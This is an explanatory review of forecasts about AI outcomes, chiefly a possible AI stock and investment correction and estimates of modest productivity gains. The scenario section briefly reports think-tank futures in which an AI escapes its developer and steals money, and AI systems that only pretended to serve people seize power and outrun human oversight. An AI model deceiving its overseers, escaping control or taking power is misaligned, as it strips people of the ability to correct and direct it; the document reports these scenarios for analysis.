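# AI outcomes between a market correction and a sudden catastrophe: the arguments and the forecasts

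## The range of outcomes and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, reasoning and programming. These systems have improved fast since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and investment in them has grown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. People expect very different results. Some expect the boom to end in a stock market fall, and others expect a useful technology that adds a little to economic growth each year. Others expect mass unemployment, a gradual loss of people's influence over the economy and the state, or a sudden disaster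 that kills a large part of humanity.

### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement about AI outcomes comes from treating three questions as one: how capable AI becomes, how it affects output and jobs, and how much harm it causes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right, because AGI could exist for years before it changes employment much.

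A new capability exists at first only inside the company that built it. It then has to enter products and working routines before it shows up in productivity figures or labour markets. Economists call this spread into use "diffusion", as distinct from invention. Diffusion can be very slow. American factories needed two to four decades to turn electric power into higher productivity across the sector. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm around one.

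The harm AI causes need not track its economic effects. A model that helps a terrorist group make a pathogen could do damage before AI has changed any economic statistic, and a model used everywhere might be quite safe.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores five imagined futures from 1 to 5 on six separate scales, including capability, adoption, labour displacement and security. An earlier edition treated job losses as part of adoption, but this one scores them separately to distinguish how widely people use AI from what it does to their work. Even the lowest capability score describes systems well beyond those of mid-2026, which already outperformed experts in some fields. Slow progress therefore no longer means weak AI, and anyone who expects small economic effects needs another reason to expect them.

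### Five outcomes on three scales

| Outcome | How capable AI becomes | Output and jobs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Any level | AI shares and AI investment fall sharply; the wider economy may slow | Lost savings and jobs, mostly recoverable |
| Slow and modest gains | Any level, if firms adopt it slowly | Growth stays near its past rate or a little above | Familiar harms such as fraud and cyberattacks |
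| Rapid job loss | Good enough to replace much office work | Employment falls fast; output may rise, or stall if spending falls with wages | Lost income and status for many people |
| Gradual loss of control | As good as people, or better, at most work and decisions | Output may boom while people matter less to it | Severe and hard to reverse, with no single disaster |
| Sudden catastrophe | Usually far beyond human level, though weaker systems might suffice in the wrong hands | Possibly a boom, then collapse | Mass death or extinction |

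Three of the five outcomes are economic events (a market correction, modest gains and job losses), and the other two, a loss of control and a catastrophe, are harms. AI capability alone does not determine whether any of the five will happen, so one person can consistently expect several of them.

People who expect a market correction usually believe that AI shares are in a bubble, with prices well above what future profits can justify. This is a belief about prices, and someone can hold it while having great faith in the technology. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) reports that the head of OpenAI has called investors "overexcited" and the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has acknowledged "elements of irrationality", though both still expect AI to transform the economy in the long run. Their long-run optimism is unsurprising because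 they sell AI, but their admission about prices runs against their own interest.

Outcomes can also follow one another, so a forecast of a crash and a forecast of a transformation can both be right, some years apart. In Slow Burn, one of the Government Office for Science scenarios, AI shares fall in 2028. Credit tightens, British business investment shrinks and many start-ups collapse, though the largest technology companies hold up and Britain avoids a recession. AI progress also slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, specialised data and better designs. By 2030 markets have mostly recovered, and developers concentrate on selling what they already have. But researchers keep looking for designs that depend less on scale. If they find one in the 2030s, the large effects arrive after all, and institutions will have either used the extra years to prepare or stopped paying attention.

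### What growth rates mean

Arguments about the economy depend on growth rates, and small differences in those rates compound. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. If it grows at a constant rate g after inflation, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (today = 1) | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
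|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 18% | 4 | 5.2 | 63 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | about 700 |

A rise in annual growth from 2.5% to 4% would be a big improvement, but the economy would still be recognisable. China grew at about 10% a year in its fastest decades, doubling its output every seven years. No large economy has sustained growth of 18% a year. Economists call growth explosive when it is many times the historical rate, and they often set the threshold at 30% a year.

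Some forecasts give a rise in the level of GDP instead of a growth rate, which can make a small effect sound large. A 5% gain spread over ten years adds only about half a percentage point to annual growth.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots five published AI futures as paths of world output per head from 2025 to 2050. The highest path is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster; others show modest growth and human extinction. O'Neill and his co-authors, who are critics of growth as a policy goal, attribute the spread largely to whether forecasters expect AGI. AI researchers do, but few economists do. The low estimates are also based only on the models of their day, such as GPT-4. This is a fair explanation of the two ends of the graph, though it doesn't settle which assumption is right.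 Output is also an incomplete measure, because it might keep rising throughout a gradual loss of human control.

### How to read a forecast

Most surveys report a median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups about the American economy: academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year. Extreme answers have little effect on a median, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell whether anyone gave one. For example, if five people forecast growth of 2%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% and 30%, the median is 2.5% and the mean is 7.9%.

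Karger and colleagues also asked for conditional forecasts, that is, forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another happens. One of their conditions was rapid AI progress, the fastest of three descriptions (slow, moderate and rapid) of what AI can do by 2030. A conditional forecast carries no information about how likely its condition is. To get the overall chance of an event A, a forecaster has to weigh the case where the condition B holds against the case where it does not:

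P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Two people can agree entirely on what rapid progress would do to growth and still disagree about growth, because they give B different odds.

A superforecaster is a person with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. That record can only come from questions whose answers are already known, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at short-term questions carries over to unprecedented events far in the future. AI specialists know the technology better, but they have no track record on AGI either.

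The wording of a question also affects forecasts, sometimes greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues count this 69-year gap as a framing effect, though some of it may reflect the time that adoption takes.

In the main forecasting surveys on AI risk, a global catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The Second World War, by common estimates, killed about 3% of the world's population. The threshold counts only deaths, so it would exclude a permanent loss of human control in which everyone stayed alive and well fed. Other researchers use much lower thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats AI misuse as large-scale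 if it causes more than a million deaths or shifts an election result by more than 3%.

### Two ways of dividing the field

The same think tank has produced one of the more detailed sets of imagined AI futures. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell five stories:

- Plateau: technical limits and a shortage of good data leave AI useful but narrow.
- Big AI: a few companies sell capable AI agents and tighten their hold on the market.
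- Diplomacy: an AI system escapes its developer's control and steals about $140,000, and the fright pushes governments into cooperation.
- Arms race: the United States and China treat AI as a military asset and build it in secret.
- Take-off: AI systems take over AI research and outrun human oversight.

The researchers sort the stories by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They concede that these two axes are "not precisely defined".

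Each story's two endings are more informative than the axes. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the Take-off story follows a single history up to 2030 and then splits. In one ending, AI systems that had only pretended to serve people seize power in 2032. In the other, growth reaches double digits, health improves and nobody is poor, but many people withdraw from civic life and the machines no longer act solely in human interest. The second ending is plainly happier, but it is close to what other writers fear as gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture without a single takeover.

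Financial trouble appears only as an episode in the Centre for Future Generations scenarios. In one Plateau ending, a giant training run disappoints, AI shares plunge, and investors cautiously return during 2028, much as they did after the dot-com bust. In Take-off, shares crash after a narrowly averted biological attack while the real economy booms. The team considered scenarios about a global economic crisis and about heavy job losses, but dropped both. They judged that a crisis matters mainly because it would leave AI developers short of funds and so make automated AI research less likely this decade, and that job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Both judgements are reasonable for a study of AI policy, but readers worried about a crash or unemployment have no scenario devoted to either.

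Readers also can't work out odds by counting the scenarios, because the team selected which ones to include and assigned no likelihoods. The team started from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. For example, they left out a future with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, though they granted that it was plausible.

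The Plateau scenario, in which AI progress stalls by late 2026, has also become dated. The Government Office for Science, citing measurements by the evaluation group METR, reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time, measured by how long they take humans, grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The slowdown in the Office's own slow scenarios comes after 2028.

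Unlike the Centre, which classifies futures, Sarma and colleagues classify experts, and they find three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, achieved by applying more computing power to roughly the present designs, with help from AI-assisted research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is the standard example. Paradigm shift advocates think AGI needs new ideas. Those who think modest innovations will be enough expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, and those who think it needs a radical departure expect it in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is in this camp because he thinks language models lack an inner model of the world and the capacity to plan.

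Economic sceptics think AGI may come early, but that regulation, the slow spread of robots, the cost of reorganising firms and public opposition will delay the economic transformation until the 2040s or later. An economic sceptic can therefore agree with Amodei about AI progress, so the archetypes cannot be ranked from bold to cautious. They are based on a reading of the literature, not a poll. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors directed and checked the work.

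All three archetypes concern timing and leave out harm. A scaling maximalist may expect cures for most diseases or human extinction, and the scheme puts both expectations in the same category. The archetypes also leave out a market correction, because the review largely assumes that investment and progress will continue at some pace. The review lists several possible causes of a new AI "winter", a long lull in research, including a technical plateau, tight credit and public backlash, but it does not work out what would follow.

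## The case for a financial correction

The argument for a correction in AI shares and investment is that companies spend far more on AI than customers pay for it, and they borrow more and more to do so. A good part of the revenue that seems to justify the spending comes from other AI companies. If investors lose confidence, the spending will fall sharply, and AI investment now accounts for so much economic growth that the damage would reach well beyond the technology industry.

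### Spending ahead of revenue

In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the economist Duncan Weldon puts 2026 investment by the largest data centre operators, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, at around $800 billion. He also cites a forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs that US AI investment will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Goldman considers these levels normal because spending on earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. However, the railway and telecoms booms both ended in crashes.

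The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has a higher estimate. He expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That would average about 3.6% of GDP a year, more than the railways, the electricity grid or the internet required. The estimate appears in 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Wall Street Journal report.

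If the hyperscalers spend $800 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, AI would eventually have to bring in about $1 trillion a year beyond what it needs to cover electricity, staff and other running costs. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life, so each year's purchases add $160 billion a year to costs. After five years, five sets of purchases overlap, and depreciation (the yearly charge for ageing equipment) reaches 5 × $160 billion = $800 billion. Investors also want a return. The $4 trillion of equipment in use is on average half worn out, so it is worth about $2 trillion, and a 10% return on that is $200 billion a year.

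OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. The sum in the example is twenty times OpenAI's revenue. The gap is smaller for the whole industry, because OpenAI is only one of the leading sellers.

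The example is also too pessimistic in some ways. Part of the $800 billion pays for ordinary cloud computing, and part pays for buildings and power lines that last for decades. Companies also earn money from AI that they don't record as AI revenue, such as when it helps Meta target advertisements.

Profits also look higher during a boom because buyers record their costs later than sellers record their revenue. A chip maker records the whole sale at once, while the buyer records only a fifth of the price as a cost in the first year. Combined company profits therefore look best while spending is rising fastest. They would come under pressure once spending levelled off, even without a crash, because depreciation would keep rising for several more years.

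### Borrowing and circular deals

For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centres mostly out of profits. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund, reports that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, the debt of companies with sound credit, rose from under 1% to 10% in two years.

Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer of the rating agency Moody's, is less worried about this and points out that the hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. This is a good argument about Microsoft or Google but a much weaker one about companies such as CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out.

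Some of the debt is also hard to see because companies keep leases and similar commitments off their balance sheets. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, expects these commitments to add about $3 trillion over the next decade. His *Foreign Affairs* essay, which 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) presents in Chinese, makes the case that AI is a bubble. He names four signs: shares cost too much, too many people hold them, companies invest too much, and companies and investors borrow too much. As evidence of over-investment, he notes that American spending on data centre construction rose by about 50% in a year while all other construction fell by 5%.

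AI companies also finance their own customers. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the standard example, a deal that promises OpenAI a $30 billion investment from the chip maker Nvidia, plus $105 billion towards one of its data centres. Because OpenAI is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, much of this money will return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Nvidia then reports higher sales, its shares become more attractive, and it can afford to finance more customers.

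The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. The investors put in about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. That is about 68 cents of financing for every dollar of promised revenue.

Sellers have long lent to their customers, and circular finance is not fraudulent. If enough people pay for ChatGPT, OpenAI can pay for its chips and every company in the loop does well. But the deals make it hard to tell how much demand comes from outside the industry, and they concentrate the losses. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia would lose part of its investment and a major customer at once, and anyone who had lent against OpenAI's promises would be less likely to be repaid.

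### How a fall in confidence would spread

A share is a claim on profits far into the future, so a small change in expectations can move its price a lot. If profits grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return of r, a share is worth next year's profit divided by (r − g). With r at 8% and g at 5%, the share is worth 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, its value falls by a quarter, to 25 times next year's profit. A rise in the required return from 8% to 9% has the same effect.

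Sharma expects a correction to start when investors require a higher return. In past bubbles, central banks often raised interest rates shortly before the end. This time, he thinks bond investors may push rates up instead, by demanding higher yields from governments that have borrowed too much. AI companies that depend on cheap credit could then no longer expand. Conditions in early December 2026 fit this account fairly well. Xinhua reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02% on 4 December, and that traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise rates the following week.

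Profit forecasts could fall for several reasons, most obviously because AI disappoints. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that tougher competition could reduce AI companies' profits and set off a correction even if AI does raise productivity. Customers would then get most of the benefit. There are already signs of this. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reports that many corporate customers have capped their spending on AI tools or mix in cheaper Chinese models. Shares could also fall because AI is too capable. Georgieva says that an alarming incident with an advanced model, or a large cyberattack, could destroy confidence.

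The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in January, traces what would happen next:

1. Technology companies cut investment sharply, and other companies spend less on adopting AI.
2. Equipment that nobody needs loses its value quickly, and moving workers and capital to other uses is costly.
3. Households whose shares have fallen spend less.
4. Countries that export chips and other hardware lose orders.
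5. Lenders everywhere become more cautious, which hurts countries with no AI industry.

AI investment adds to growth only when it rises, so a high but steady level adds nothing. Goldman forecasts that it will rise by 0.7% of American GDP in 2027 but by only 0.3% in 2028, which would more than halve its contribution to growth even if all goes well. If investment fell back in 2028 to its 2026 share of GDP, it would subtract about 0.7 percentage points from growth. Part of that loss would fall on Asia, which makes much of the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

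For the third step, economists often assume that households cut their spending by 2 to 5 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If American households lost $10 trillion, they would spend $200 billion to $500 billion less a year, or roughly 0.6% to 1.6% of GDP.

The IMF's estimate of the total damage from an AI bust has grown. In January 2026 it cited a scenario from October 2025 in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit took 0.4 percentage points off world growth in 2026. The October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* (2026) presents new scenarios alongside its main forecast. According to 凤凰网's digest, the worst of the three AI scenarios takes up to 1.3 points off world growth in 2028. In that scenario, AI falls short of its promise or earns much less than investors expected, American investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. In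 the other two, AI raises productivity, either smoothly or after a period of shortages and higher inflation. The IMF stresses that the bust is not a forecast, and it does not rank the scenarios by likelihood.

The two estimates describe different events, so the threefold increase does not mean that the same crash would now do three times the harm. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) gives the IMF's main forecast as 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Subtracting the larger estimate, 1.3 points, from 3.4% still leaves growth of about 2%, which would be a bad year but far better than 2009, when world output shrank. The main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the 1.3 points would come on top of that slowdown.

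Georgieva is more alarmed than one would expect from these numbers alone. She warned in November that the world economy is "standing on one leg" (Wilkins, 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*).

### The reply from revenue growth

Defenders of the boom reply that the revenue gap reflects a single moment in a market that is growing very fast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, revenue of $50 billion a year would reach $1 trillion in about 22 months. It would take a little over four years if revenue doubled every year, and more than eleven if it grew by 30% a year. The defenders' case therefore depends mostly on how long the fast growth lasts. Even Sharma grants that AI companies earn about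 three times as much as internet, cloud and mobile app companies did at a similar stage.

By the end of November, however, OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Customers were unenthusiastic about its new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI responds that its advertising business is growing quickly and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity.

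Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about a whole industry, especially since the company's rival Anthropic dominates sales to businesses. But they still count against the defenders' case, which depends on growth staying exceptional for years.

A second reply is that AI could benefit the economy as a whole. Georgieva thinks it could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so this would be worth $600 billion in the first year and about $6 trillion a year after ten years. Those gains would easily cover the cost of the data centres, but it is less certain that they would reach the shareholders, for the reason the IMF gave in April.

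High prices can also be rational before anyone knows how the technology will turn out. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an August 2026 analysis in which economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) made this point. On their "rational view", investors can lose only what they put in, while it is very hard to put a limit on what they could gain. For example, if a company has a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 billion and a 90% chance of being worth $20 billion, a fair price today is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 20 = $118 billion. If the company turns out to be worth $20 billion, its shares fall by 83% even though the earlier price was fair, so a crash does not prove that there was a bubble.

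On the ECB economists' "behavioural view", investors are overconfident, and the fall is faster and deeper. The economists do not choose between the two views, and the truth may well be a mixture. They argue that both imply a boom and then a correction at some point. This prediction is weaker without a date or a starting price, because shares could double first and then fall back to where they are now without contradicting it.

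### The market in late 2026 and the odds of a crash

AI shares had been falling for weeks when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, had reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November, after elections in which opponents of data centre construction did well, an index of chip makers fell as much as 11.2% during the day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also reports that the bank UBS thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028.

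Anthropic raised $81 billion, the largest share sale in history, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, and fell 9.1% the next day. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on that second day, leaving it more than 10% below its October record. The Nasdaq index, which includes more technology companies, was then down for the year. Investors call any fall of 10% a correction, so a correction can be much milder than a collapse in AI investment.

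AI shares had partly recovered by 1 December, then fell again. On 4 December the S&P 500 lost 1.5% and Nvidia lost 7.8%, although Nvidia also had its own problems, including a Senate inquiry into where its chips had gone. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) notes that more shares in the index rose than fell that day. So far, investors seem to be pulling out of AI companies and their suppliers, with little sign of a general panic.

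Professionals disagree about what comes next. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expected the falls to continue, while Goldman Sachs still forecast 8,700 for the S&P 500, about 19% above its level on 4 December. Gary Gensler, a former head of the American stock market regulator, says AI is already a bubble and the only question is whether a mild recession or something worse follows, though he does not claim to know when. In early October, the investor Ray Dalio thought the bubble was close to bursting, while Mike Novogratz, another investor, agreed that it was a huge bubble but thought the mania had yet to peak.

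The best survey evidence is older. The Bank of America polled 190 fund managers, who together looked after $512 billion, in February 2026. Cingari (2026), in *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows*, gives the results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are AI shares in a bubble? | Yes 44%, no 45% |
| What is the biggest "tail risk" (an unlikely but very damaging event)? | AI bubble 25%, inflation 20%, disorderly rise in bond yields 17% |
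| What is the likeliest source of a credit crisis? | Private equity and private credit 43%, hyperscalers' AI spending 30% |

The 25% in the second row is the share of managers who named an AI bubble as their biggest worry, not the chance of a crash. A manager could give that answer while thinking a crash quite unlikely. The managers were also investing optimistically, with unusually little cash and their strongest preference for shares since December 2024. Perhaps they expected to sell before prices fell, but not all of them could do so.

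Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a company's failure to repay its debts, come closer to a market price for the risk of default. The yearly cost of the insurance, divided by the share of the debt that lenders would lose in a default, gives a rough yearly probability of default. If a year's insurance costs 6% of the debt and lenders would lose 60%, the implied chance of default is 10% a year. The true chance is usually lower, because sellers of the insurance want a profit for bearing the risk. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record in early November, which is a serious warning about the most indebted AI companies but little evidence about Microsoft's risk of default.

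None of these investors, banks and institutions gave a probability for a crash of a specific size by a specific date. The evidence supports a fairly high chance of further large falls in AI shares in the next few years, but not a precise figure. It is weaker still on whether a recession would follow.

### Whether a crash would stop the technology

Earlier crashes ruined investors but left the technology in place. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, yet the railway network more than doubled in those years as companies finished lines they had already begun. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Many telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought them cheaply. Internet use kept growing, and the American recession of 2001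 was mild.

Sharma expects AI to follow this pattern. He thinks a crash would wipe out many of the world's roughly 70,000 AI start-ups and leave a few strong survivors to develop the technology further, though the full productivity gains might take decades to appear. He also cites 2018 research from Texas Tech, Texas A&M and Vlerick Business School, which found that the most radical innovations of the past two centuries had all produced major share bubbles. If that is right, a bubble is almost a sign of an important technology. But radical innovations are easier to recognise afterwards, and the finding doesn't help predict when a crash will happen.

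AI chips age much faster than rails and cables. A railway line built in 1847 was still useful in 1900, while an AI chip may be out of date in five years. A crash would leave behind lasting buildings and power connections, but the chips inside the buildings would need regular replacement.

Even so, capacity would take some time to shrink. Suppose that spending on equipment doubled every year until it reached $800 billion, and that equipment works for exactly five years. When the crash comes, the equipment still working is what was bought in the last five years, for $50 billion, $100 billion, $200 billion, $400 billion and $800 billion, or $1,550 billion in all. The table shows how this stock would change after the crash, in billions of dollars at the original purchase price.

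| Years after the crash | Spending stays at $800 billion | Spending halves | Spending stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| 1 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

If spending halved, capacity would keep growing for three years, because most of the equipment due for replacement was bought when spending was much lower. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, which the table does not include. Capacity would begin to fall within a year only if spending stopped almost completely, and hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses have little reason to cut that deeply.

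The more immediate danger is to the companies that develop the models. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion fundraising round, which would cover about four and a half months of losses at that rate. Anthropic, with $81 billion from its share sale, could survive a long period without new funding. A crash might therefore leave fewer companies in control of advanced AI. It would probably also lower the price of renting chips, which would help researchers and small companies that still had money.

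Those who think a crash would slow AI progress, such as the Centre for Future Generations, focus on this loss of funds. Georgieva worries that investors might pull out just because productivity doesn't rise at once, since she thinks people overestimate what new technologies do in the short run and underestimate what they do in the long run. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, also expects some difficulties in the short run but believes AI will eventually raise what the economy can produce.

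The precedents support Sharma and Warsh's view that the technology would survive a crash, but they are less useful for predicting how quickly it would advance afterwards. Railways and the internet could spread using equipment that investors had already paid for, while the most advanced AI models have so far needed larger and newer collections of chips every year. A deep crash could plausibly delay new advanced models by several years, though the delay would be shorter if researchers found ways to make progress with less computing power.

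## The case for slow and modest economic gains

AI could keep improving after a market crash and still add little to economic growth. People who expect this think AI is useful but makes only some work cheaper, and they think firms will need decades to reorganise around it. If they are right, much of today's investment is too early or too large. O'Reilly, a publisher of technology books, compares the spending in that case to the excess fibre-optic cable of 1999 and expects investors to write most of it off.

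### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculated that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. TFP is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

His method rests on Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up savings across an economy. If some kind of work makes up 5% of the economy and a new tool makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 5% × 10% = 0.5%. For AI, the sum becomes:

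TFP gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × cost saving

Acemoglu took the three inputs from earlier research:

- About 20% of work is exposed to AI, meaning that AI could greatly speed it up. This comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.
- About 23% of the exposed work is worth automating, because for the rest the system would cost more than it saved.
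- AI cuts labour costs by about 27% where firms use it. This is the average of two experiments, one on customer support (14%) and one on writing (40%). Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%. In a draft from April 2024, the assumed cost saving was slightly larger and the result was 0.71%, which many people still quote.

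Both figures cover a whole decade, so the gain is only about 0.07% a year. Some commentators overlook this. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, compares the 0.71% with a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold, but it is about 250-fold when both are annual rates. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), written by an economist about Acemoglu's draft, calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

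GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, because a more productive economy attracts investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high and lowers it to 0.53%. The experiments measured tasks that are easy to learn, where everyone can tell a good result from a bad one. Many other tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, depend on context and have no clear measure of success. AI trained on examples of such work may only match the average person who does it. Korinek replies that difficulty is a matter of degree, so AI will handle progressively harder tasks as it improves.

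### Changing one input at a time

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The table changes them separately and then together.

| Assumption | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 40% of work exposed, instead of 20% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| All exposed work worth automating, instead of 23% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
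| Labour costs fall by 54%, instead of 27% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Labour costs in automated tasks fall to zero | 2.5% | 0.24% |
| 40% exposed, all of it worth automating, labour costs down 54% | 11.5% | 1.1% |

The 23% figure lowers the estimate the most, since it removes more than three-quarters of the possible gain, but it also has the weakest basis. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system tailored to a single task. A small bakery, for example, would never recover the cost of a camera system to check its ingredients. By contrast, a single language model subscription can help with letters, accounts and computer code, so the true share for office work is probably well above 23%.

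But no single correction would raise Acemoglu's estimate enough to imply a boom. Even if every exposed task were worth automating, AI would add less than 0.3% a year. For AI to add a full percentage point, all three inputs would have to rise a lot.

They might well do so if AI keeps improving. The economist Tom Cunningham, who has surveyed the published growth forecasts, objects that the low ones assume AI stays as capable as it was when someone measured it. This is a serious problem for a ten-year forecast. The exposure study dates from 2023, and the customer support experiment used an even older model. Since then, AI has gone from completing software tasks that take a person a few minutes to completing ones that take many hours. Better models raise the share of work exposed, the share worth automating and the saving on each task.

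The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) shows how much depends on the inputs. It uses Acemoglu's formula but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and it arrives at a gain of 1.5% by 2035, more than twice his figure. Other forecasters use other methods and end up much further away:

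| Forecast | Effect on growth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 percentage points a year | AI makes few tasks much cheaper |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | About 0.15 points a year | Same formula, more exposed work |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | About 0.5 points a year | Regulation and habit slow adoption |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | Firms adopt whatever pays |
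| Korinek's fast scenario | GDP growth reaches 18% a year | AI learns to do the hard tasks too |

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the channels that matter most. Hulten's theorem, which he uses, deals with making existing work cheaper and is a poor guide to new products or to AI that speeds up science. Most of the gain from electricity came from things that nobody could make before, which an economist who counted only the savings on candles and steam would have missed.

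Acemoglu's best defence is that adoption takes time. If firms need years to put a new model to use, most of the gains in the first decade will come from fairly old models, and later progress will matter less than Cunningham suggests. The low estimate therefore depends on how slowly firms adopt AI, which the formula does not explain.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to keep getting better but think its economic effects will take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so they expect it to transform the economy eventually.

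Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages between an advance in AI and its economic effects, using software as the example:

1. Methods: language models get better at writing code.
2. Products: companies build coding agents, programs that use the models to carry out whole tasks.
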